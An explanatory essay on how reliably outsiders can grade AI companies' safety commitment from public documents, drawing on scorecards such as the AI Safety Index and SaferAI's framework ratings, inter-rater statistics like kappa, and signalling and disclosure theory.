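# How reliably outsiders can rate an AI developer's commitment to safety from public documents

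## What is being rated, and what would make a rating reliable

In AI safety, a scorecard is a published rating of several AI companies against a common list of criteria, or indicators. The companies develop large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. The outsiders who compile scorecards rarely have inside access, meaning permission to examine a company's records and systems and to question its staff, so they work mostly from public material.

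The *AI Safety Index*, released in July 2026 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the US company Anthropic a C+ and the French company Mistral an F. Readers will want to know what these grades imply about how each company behaves internally, such as whether its managers would hold back a profitable model that failed a safety test. The grades may be accurate for both companies, or they may reflect little more than how much each one publishes.

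Journalists report the grades as news, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names regulators, investors and businesses that build on the models as likely users of such assessments. Engineers choosing an employer also have an interest in them. A wrong grade could lead a regulator to scrutinize the wrong company, or an investor or job seeker to choose a firm that takes larger risks than its grade suggests.

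### The documents and who writes them

Most of the evidence comes from the companies under assessment.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | How it intends to find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models |
| Model card, or system card | The company, when it releases a model | The abilities, tests and safeguards of that one model |
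| Research paper | Company researchers, sometimes with outside co-authors | Methods and results on a particular safety problem |
| Blog posts and web policies | The company | Announcements, rules of use, procedures for staff who want to report a concern |
| Testimony and interviews | Executives, answering legislators or journalists | Views on risk, regulation and the company's own plans |
| Survey response | The company, at a rater's request | Answers on matters that it has not otherwise disclosed |
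| News reports, test results, outside reviews | Journalists, academics, independent testers | Incidents, undisclosed practices, measured behaviour of models |

The safety framework matters most to many raters. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes its four usual parts: the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards required at each level of ability, and the arrangements for making sure staff follow the policy. The framework's core is a set of conditional rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company must have a certain safeguard in place, and it should pause if it cannot.

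Publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A company may therefore have a framework because of legal advice as much as concern about safety.

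Ratings depend on which documents raters count. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, scored all public documents in 2024 and then narrowed its scope to frameworks alone. They argue that a framework is an ongoing commitment, while a model card or a paper may record something the company did once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 (people attack a model to see what goes wrong, without a fixed list of dangers). If the current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether it continues or was an experiment that ended. Large companies also publish more than small ones, and model cards vary in depth even within one company. The Future of Life Institute instead draws on every kind of document in the table, which gives its raters more evidence but makes that evidence less comparable.

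### Promises, conduct and commitment

A "safety" grade may measure what a company has promised, what it has done, or what it would do for safety even against its own interests.

Promises are the easiest to read, but their meaning is not always clear. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. No later decision would clearly break a promise worded this way. Vague wording also makes it harder to judge whether companies have kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which covers 16 companies and 30 indicators, the ambiguous wording of the commitments was a main source of initial disagreement among the scorers.

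Outsiders can see only part of what a developer does. The US company xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders could see that the card was missing, but not whether xAI had run the tests and withheld the results or had not run them.

A company is committed to safety only if it would delay a profitable release, turn away a large customer or give up a lead over a competitor when safety required it. No document shows this directly, because it depends on what people would do in a situation that may not have arisen yet. A company can promise to do the right thing without giving anything up. The closest evidence in the public record is a case where a company did make such a sacrifice. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model,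 over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. This is better evidence than a policy statement, but it concerns one decision about military customers. It would be a stretch to infer from it how the same managers would treat a dangerous model with a rival a month behind.

Alaga and colleagues make a similar division in their rubric. They ask whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if staff followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can get any assurance about either. To judge whether a company will follow its framework, they suggest asking whether the responsible staff have enough time and money, whether the company rewards them for compliance, and whether they are protected from interference by, for example, the product team. These are sensible questions, but almost all the information needed to answer them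 is held inside the company.

An overall letter grade usually combines what a company promises, what it does, and how its models perform. The Future of Life Institute, for example, averages grades for separate domains, including one for published frameworks, one for the tests companies have carried out, and one for models' performance on safety benchmarks. A C+ could therefore reflect good promises and middling conduct, or the reverse.

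### Reliability and validity

Suppose five people eat at a restaurant and rate the hygiene of its kitchen, which none of them can see. The tablecloths are white, the cutlery shines and the waiters are neat, so all five give it nine out of ten. The next morning an inspector finds raw chicken dripping onto the salad. The diners agreed with each other but were all wrong, because they had judged the kitchen by the dining room.

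Ratings can be reliable without being valid. A rating is reliable if another competent rater with the same evidence would give about the same score. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is commitment to safety and not the amount of documentation. A rating needs both. If scores vary widely between raters, a single rater's score is of little use. If raters agree, they may be right, or they may all have relied on the same irrelevant feature.

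A little algebra makes the point exact. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, set out the classical theory, which treats any observed score as a true score plus an error. For company ratings it helps to split the error in two. Write the score that rater *r* gives company *i* as

S(i,r) = C(i) + D(i) + e(i,r)

where C is the company's commitment, D is the lift or penalty that all raters give it for the quantity and polish of its documents, and e is the individual rater's own error. Now take two raters of the same company and subtract one score from the other. C and D both cancel, and only the difference between the individual errors remains. Comparing raters can therefore show how large e is, but it can never separate C from D. Adding raters and averaging does not help either: the average of e shrinks, and D stays as large as it was.

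There is good reason to think that D is not zero. Stelling and colleagues say their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Hospital ratings carry a similar risk of underrating. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, Smitmanis Lyle, Björkdahl and colleagues (2026) had raters judge from patients' records whether psychiatric wards in Stockholm followed a care programme. The raters counted anything missing from the record as not done, and the researchers warn that this may understate good practice that nobody wrote down. Those wards had standard templates to fill in, whereas AI companies choose much of what they record in public.

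### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 traces of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. Some of that agreement would have arisen by luck, and Cohen's kappa removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

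Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. One obstetrician called 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree in 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of cases. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when nearly all scores are the same. For example, two raters might mark 50 indicators as "met" or "not met" and disagree on ten, five in each direction.

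| | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Disagree | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks evenly spread | 20 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Nearly all "not met" | 0 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

The raters agreed 80% of the time in both rows. In the lower row, each rater found five cases where a company had met an indicator, but they never picked the same case. All of their agreement came from the many cases where a company had obviously failed to meet an indicator.

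Safety ratings can easily cluster at one end of the scale. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Two raters would agree about nearly all of them, but their agreement would be almost no evidence of whether they could recognise a good process.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree, however. On one item of the Stockholm checklist, eight raters reached 97% agreement but a kappa of only 0.027, because almost every answer was the same. Smitmanis Lyle and colleagues reasonably conclude that kappa understated the agreement there, but the data could not show that the raters could tell one case from another. It is therefore best to report both percent agreement and kappa, along with how the scores were spread.

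Agreement is also hard to estimate with few raters and few cases. In the example by Vanbelle and colleagues, kappa for all five obstetricians is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67. One of the five called traces abnormal far more often than the others, and without that person kappa rises to 0.75. A scorecard covering nine companies has fewer cases per indicator than the 20 traces in that example, and one severe grader could have just as large an effect.

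Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, and compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters. It also works with missing scores, as long as at least two raters have judged each case (Zapf, Castell, Morawietz and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*). This is useful for expert panels where not everyone grades everything. *K-Alpha Calculator*, a paper on software for computing alpha, explains that the measure can also account for the distance between scores. With letter grades, a gap between C and C+ would count for much less than a gap between A and F.

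Rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the companies. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. If one rater gives three companies B, C and D and another gives them C, D and F, the rank correlation is 1 although the raters gave no company the same grade. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) warns against using correlation as a substitute for agreement. A job seeker choosing between two offers needs the order to be right, but a legislator who wants to know whether any company is careful enough needs accurate grades. Two raters with the same ranking may give the legislator opposite answers.

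### The missing criterion

Checking a score's validity normally requires a criterion, an independent measure of the truth to compare it with. For example, a hospital can compare a radiologist's reading of a scan with what the surgeon later finds, and an employer can compare aptitude test results with later job performance. Geijer and colleagues note that validity is often hard to assess without a reference standard, and that studies then assess reliability instead.

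Raters of AI companies cannot see the true value they are trying to estimate, which is what managers would do when safety became expensive. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Every test of validity is therefore indirect, and each has its own weakness.

Researchers can compare one scorecard with another, but if both rest on the same documents, they will share D. They can also check whether high scorers later keep their promises, but they usually have to rely on public evidence for that too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* credits a company only where the evidence is publicly verifiable, and one of its indicators concerns security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on that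 security, so a firm that guards its weights well and says nothing would look the same as one that leaves them exposed.

Leaks, lawsuits and official investigations reveal some of what happens inside AI companies, but they cover only some companies and are more common when something has gone wrong. Cases from other industries where the truth eventually came out can show how far ratings and pledges differed from what companies actually did. Applying those findings to AI companies assumes that they behave roughly as other firms do.

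The most direct remedy would be an audit. Alaga and colleagues propose that auditors apply the rubric with access to confidential information, interview key staff and witness safety tests. The auditors would see budgets, lines of authority and perhaps records of past decisions in which safety and profit conflicted. But Alaga and colleagues also note that an audit succeeds only if the company cooperates fully and does not interfere.

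## What theory says a company's words can reveal

Without such an audit, a rater has to infer a company's commitment from what it chooses to say and do in public. Economists have studied such problems since the 1970s. Their models have a sender (here, the company), who knows something, and a receiver (the rater), who must decide how far to believe the sender. Treating a company as one person with one goal is a crude simplification, but the models help to show which public evidence deserves weight.

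### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and isn't bound by it. "We take safety very seriously" is a typical case. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want partly different things.

*Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture by Wolitzky (2024), sets out the standard example. The truth is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here θ can stand for a company's commitment to safety, which the company knows and the rater does not. The rater wants to give a score equal to θ, but the company wants a score of θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual score and the one it wanted.

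Exact claims cannot be credible when a company wants to be rated above its true commitment to safety. If the rater believed every claim, a company with a true commitment of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would claim 0.6. If the rater then started subtracting 0.1 from every claim, the company would claim 0.7.

Vaguer statements can work. Suppose companies say only "low" or "high", and those below some cutoff t say "low". A rater who hears "low" knows that θ lies between 0 and t, and gives the midpoint, t/2. A rater who hears "high" gives (1 + t)/2. The arrangement is stable if a company exactly at the cutoff does not care which word it uses. Its preferred score, t + b, must then lie halfway between the two scores on offer:

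t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = 0.5 − 2b

When b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and a company gets a score of 0.15 for saying "low" or 0.65 for saying "high". A company whose true level is 0.2 would like a score of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the company truthfully says "low". It would exaggerate a little if it could, but saying "high" would raise its score too far. When b = 0.25, the cutoff is zero, so every company says "high" and outsiders learn nothing from it.

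A smaller bias leaves room for more than two messages:

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

These are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the company's messages carry no information and the rater ignores them. Even in the best case, each band is 4b wider than the one below it. At b = 0.02, the lowest message places a company within a band 0.04 wide, and the highest within a band 0.36 wide. The messages are more precise about bad companies than about good ones because companies are tempted to overstate their commitment and never to understate it. Wolitzky notes that, for the same reason, a sender with an upward bias can credibly admit to being at the very bottom. An AI company's admission that a safeguard failed is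 therefore more credible than its assurance that one worked.

The bias b measures how much better than the truth a company would like to look. A company has some reasons not to want to look much better than it is. Regulators who overrate it may hold it to standards that it cannot meet, and employees who joined because of an undeserved reputation may leave and talk to journalists. But many companies probably just want the best rating they can get. If a company wants a regulator to leave it alone whatever the truth is, its cheap talk about whether the regulator should intervene conveys no information.

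Comparisons may be more informative than boasts. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so has no reason to lie about which is better. By naming the better one, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company's statement that its tests for cyberattack risks are more mature than its tests for biological risks may be informative, even if "our tests are rigorous" is not. This reasoning fails if the company gains more from a good reputation in one area, for instance because its customers mostly worry about cyberattacks.

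### When silence is bad news

Outsiders can check some of what companies publish. They can rerun a benchmark on a public model, and a named outside tester can confirm or deny having done a test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. Under verifiable disclosure, a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed verifiable claims with a model of a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may conceal any of the data but may not misreport it. Milgrom proved, using an argument he credits largely to Sanford Grossman, that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding it.

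Suppose five companies have run the same safety test and scored 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If all stay silent, outsiders assume each scored the average, 6, so the companies with 10 and 8 are better off publishing. The average of the silent ones is now 4, so the company with 6 publishes too. That leaves an average of 3, and the company with 4 publishes. Only the company with 2 is still silent, and outsiders can infer that it is hiding a low score.

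This is the best theoretical argument for scoring silence as failure, as many scorecards do. It also gives companies a reason to publish. But it depends on strong assumptions, several of which are doubtful for AI companies.

Publishing may take staff time or give competitors useful information. Suppose that in the example above, these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 2.5 points. The companies with 10 and 8 still publish. The company with 6 would be left with 3.5, which is less than the average of 4 that outsiders assign to the silent companies, so it doesn't publish. As a result, outsiders underrate this middling company and overrate the worst one.

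Outsiders may also not know whether there is anything to disclose. Raters of AI companies, unlike the buyer in Milgrom's model, cannot check the statement "I have reported everything I know", as with the missing model card for Grok 4. A company that has hidden a bad result can therefore look the same to them as one that never ran the test.

Security is a more legitimate reason for silence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside evaluators could test safeguards more thoroughly if companies gave them filter thresholds and the weights of the classifiers that block dangerous requests, but a leak could help attackers get around those safeguards. Companies also may not be free to disclose on their own what they have shared with governments or with each other, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the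 White House?* points out. A careless company can give the same reasons, which makes silence hard for outsiders to interpret.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that would make a developer's silence easier to interpret. Outside evaluators would review the developer from within. The developer could block publication of their findings but would have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Outsiders would then know that the developer had withheld findings, though they still could not tell whether the findings were embarrassing or dangerous.

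Companies can also publish selectively. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that every fact left out is no better than the weakest one shown. Similarly, if a company ran 40 tests and described ten in its model card, a reader should assume that the other 30 results were no better than the weakest of the ten, but in practice readers seldom know how many tests a company ran.

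Companies' disclosures fit this pattern fairly well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that they share less about risks than about abilities, scoring 32% on risks. It notes that results on abilities help sell the product. Nine companies published a list of the risks they consider, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work.

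A report can be true but too vague to be useful. In Milgrom's model, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much. Readers of safety reports have reason to be equally suspicious. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and that the results they report are often too vague to inform policy. A good result with safeguards on does not show what the model could do for someone who got around them.

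### Costly acts

Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explains how an act can convey what words cannot. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is. If degrees are easier for more able people to complete, some degrees may seem worth the effort only to them. Employers can then infer ability from such a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

An expensive action helps raters identify careful companies only if careless ones would not find it worth copying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for care is worth $100 million to any company. Delaying a release by three months for extra tests costs a careful company $60 million, because it had planned most of the tests anyway, and a careless one $150 million, so only the careful company delays. If the delay cost each of them $60 million, both would delay, and raters could not tell them apart.

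*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. CSET defines a costly signal slightly differently, as a statement or action whose sender loses something by backing down. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that a developer's "Trust me" is a problem if no cost comes with it. CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost. The table gives an example of each from CSET's summary, along with how easily an AI company could reverse the act and how well outsiders could check it.

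| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example | Can the company reverse it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Yes, by rewriting the commitment | The wording, yes; the conduct, only in part |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | It cannot recover the money, but it can stop using the facilities | Only if it itemises the spending |
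| Installment cost | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips | Yes, by stopping | Yes, if outsiders take part |
| Reducible cost | At the start, with a chance to earn it back | Research into models whose workings people can interpret | It may profit from the work | Published research, yes; its use in products, rarely |

Most of what scorecards count is a company's attempt to tie its own hands by making public commitments that would hurt it to break. A published framework is a credible signal only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. Vague wording makes a breach harder to notice. A company can also change the text, as Anthropic did when it amended a core safety principle. A researcher at the AI Now Institute criticised that change. Private assurances are weaker still, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise whose wording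 nobody can establish. In the forum thread *Anthropic AI made the right call*, participants argued about whether Anthropic had ever promised not to push forward the frontier of AI abilities. Some recalled senior staff giving that impression, but nobody could produce a quotation.

Holding back a product is usually better evidence. CSET's study discusses Anthropic's decision to delay its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable one, and treats the lost revenue as an installment cost. In a larger case in April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too capable at cyberattacks for general release, and gave access only to selected technology partners. The system card cost little compared with the sales that Anthropic may have given up. Outsiders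 could confirm that the model was not on general sale, but they could not see how much revenue the company had lost or rule out other motives, such as fear of lawsuits or the publicity gained by withholding a model as too dangerous to sell. The company could also reverse the decision at any time.

A rater also needs to know who made the choice. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request. The two limited releases look much alike from outside, but OpenAI's is much weaker evidence of the company's own disposition, because a careless company might also comply with a government's request.

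Government policy can also strengthen a signal by making it more expensive to send. Chatham House describes a June 2026 directive that told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. A company that keeps such restrictions now does so knowing that it stands to lose government contracts.

Even a sound inference about a company's current managers may not hold later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two problems they identify also apply, with some adjustment, to companies. First, the stakes may grow. An aggressive actor can behave well for years and still come out ahead if the eventual gain from breaking its word is large enough, so a company that gave up $200 million for safety might not give up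 $200 billion. Second, the actor may change. If a company replaces its chief executive or comes to depend on new investors, its past sacrifices are evidence about people who no longer make its decisions.

### How far each piece of evidence should move a rater

Bayes' rule turns these arguments into numbers. A rater starts with some probability that a company is careful, and multiplies the odds by how much more often careful companies produce the evidence than careless ones do:

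new odds = old odds × (share of careful companies that do it / share of careless companies that do it)

Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless companies, so a rater who knows nothing else about a company gives it a 50% chance of being careful. Suppose also that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones publish a safety framework, while 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones take some costly step, such as delaying a profitable release. These numbers are invented.

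| What the rater sees | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| No framework | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| A costly step | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| No costly step | 40 | 90 | 31% |

A published safety framework barely raises the estimate of a company's commitment to safety, because most careless companies have one too. If a company has none, the estimate falls considerably. Where the law requires every company to publish a framework, only its content can help outsiders judge that commitment.

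The costly step is strong evidence in this example only because careless companies rarely take it. If a government request led 55% of careless companies to take it, the 86% would fall to 52%.

Adding up many documents does not easily solve the problem. Ten independent documents, each as informative as the framework, would together raise the chance that a company is committed to safety from 50% to about 85%. But documents from one company are seldom independent. The same policy team may write all ten, and a company that can produce one polished document can usually produce the rest. A scorecard that gives points for each document may count the same fact, that the company has a good policy team, ten times.

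The Bayesian example and the cheap-talk model both imply that documents that are easy to produce should identify the worst companies better than the best. Most companies with very low scores should have weak practices, though a few will have had good reasons for silence. Companies with high scores should vary a lot in what they do when safety becomes expensive. The prediction would be wrong if high scores predicted conduct as accurately as low scores. It also assumes that most companies publish. When a practice is new and only the most careful companies have adopted it, its presence can be informative too.

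### When the writers are sincere

The models so far assume that a company knows how careful it is and decides what to admit. But in a large organisation, the people who write the safety policy may fully believe it and have little say over what gets released.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that organisations adopt the offices, rules and procedures the outside world expects because these bring legitimacy and resources. The procedures may fit badly with the daily work, so the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids inspecting the work too closely. Meyer and Rowan call this lasting gap between displayed policy and practice "decoupling". An AI company, for example, might set up a safety committee, give it a charter and publish its rules, while the product team goes on setting release dates. This can happen without anyone lying,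 so a rater who interviewed the committee's members and found them sincere still couldn't conclude that the committee affects release decisions.

Ratings can widen the gap by drawing a company's effort toward what outsiders can measure. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus, even though the bonus would produce more of what the employer can measure.

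A safety team faces a similar choice if investors and journalists follow its company's grade. Working on the framework may raise the grade, but looking for flaws in an unreleased model will not. If the team's hours are fixed, improving the grade may therefore reduce safety. The effect is weaker where the two tasks support each other. A team must run tests before it can publish detailed results, so an indicator that requires results should divert less effort than one that requires only a policy.

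Gaming would also make the worst companies harder to identify. If careless companies learned what raters look for, and the share of them with a framework rose from 80% to 94%, the absence of a framework would lower the estimate only from 50% to 45%.

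## How the published scorecards work and what they found

Four scorecards show the main ways of turning public documents into a grade. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score safety frameworks against a long checklist. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares what companies disclose with what they promised the US government. AI Lab Watch, a website where Stein-Perlman (2025) tracked companies' work on extreme risks, was last updated in September 2025. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria graded from A to F but did not apply it to any company.

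| Scorecard | Companies | Evidence | Criteria | Who scores | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | 9 | Public material up to June 3, 2026, and a survey | 37 indicators in six domains | Seven outside experts | 0.33 to 2.66, out of 4.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Safety frameworks only | 65 weighted criteria | Four researchers | 8% to 34% |
| White House study | 16 | Companies' own disclosures up to December 31, 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | The study's four authors | 13% to 83% |

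### Grades from a panel: the AI Safety Index

The institute's staff first fill in a grading sheet for each domain, listing what they found about every company under each indicator. Most of this information comes from the companies' own documents. Staff also send each company a questionnaire, nearly half of which is about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai.

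Seven experts, mostly academics, then read the sheets for the domains they know about and give each company a letter grade in each one. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute turns the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averages them across reviewers, and then averages the six domains to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
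|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
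| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The numerical scores are more informative than the overall letter grades. A C+ begins at 2.3, and the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 in the previous edition. In summer 2026 OpenAI scored 2.28, which is listed as a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text. Axios reported the C. One reviewer changing one grade slightly could cause a fall of 0.03. xAI received an F, with a score 0.05 below the cutoff for a D−.

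The six domains measure different things. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company got more than a D+. "Current harms" includes four sets of benchmarks, which test how models behave, such as whether they refuse dangerous requests. A company cannot raise its benchmark results by writing a better policy. But the results describe a product, and a company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests because customers dislike scandals, yet still neglect risks that customers never see. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both got their best grade, a C−, in current harms, although neither has published a safety framework.

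Even within that domain, a single letter grade reflects several kinds of evidence, since reviewers also considered lawsuits, safety incidents and military contracts. The institute says benchmark results should count as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", because many harms are hard to measure or to attribute to a company.

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are particularly weak evidence of commitment. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

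A company's view on such a ban is a policy opinion. A company that is careful about safety might not sign because it thinks a ban is unenforceable. It might also sign without being careful, because it expects no ban to happen. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and the company got an F for existential safety. No leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, although 15 of their staff did.

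These indicators have little direct effect on the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That is still enough to reorder companies that are nearly tied. Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether the survey or the signature made the difference, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

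The survey probably matters more for the evidence it supplies to other domains than for the credit companies get for answering it. Meta, for instance, used the survey to describe a whistleblowing policy that it does not publish in full. A company that ignores the survey loses both that credit and the chance to fill gaps in its record.

Answering can also invite criticism. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing of its models relates to their use inside the company. It said outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. Other companies may do the same or worse, but without a similar disclosure, reviewers had nothing specific to criticise.

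A panel's main advantage is that its members can weigh a policy against what the company has done. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. A checklist of policies would have missed this. But outsiders cannot retrace how a reviewer got from a long grading sheet to a D+. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, that discretionary weights make grades less consistent, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

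### Scoring the text of promises: SaferAI

Stelling and colleagues give their scorers much less discretion by providing a checklist for each of their 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal for managing AI risk that adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area. A company could meet it by naming a number of deaths for biological risks and a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks.

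Scorers choose from seven levels. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough treatment. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. The researchers published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers can find the sentence behind any score they dispute.

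Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. xAI and Nvidia got 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

The criteria are deliberately ambitious, so these percentages do not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. To show what is already feasible, they also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion.

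| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that a competitor has already described. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored 0%. In risk analysis, the best passages from all twelve frameworks combined would earn only 39%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

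However, the ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of twelve scores also tends to select the scorers' most generous mistakes. If all twelve frameworks deserved 25% on a criterion and a scorer mistakenly gave one of them 50%, the ceiling for that criterion would be 50%.

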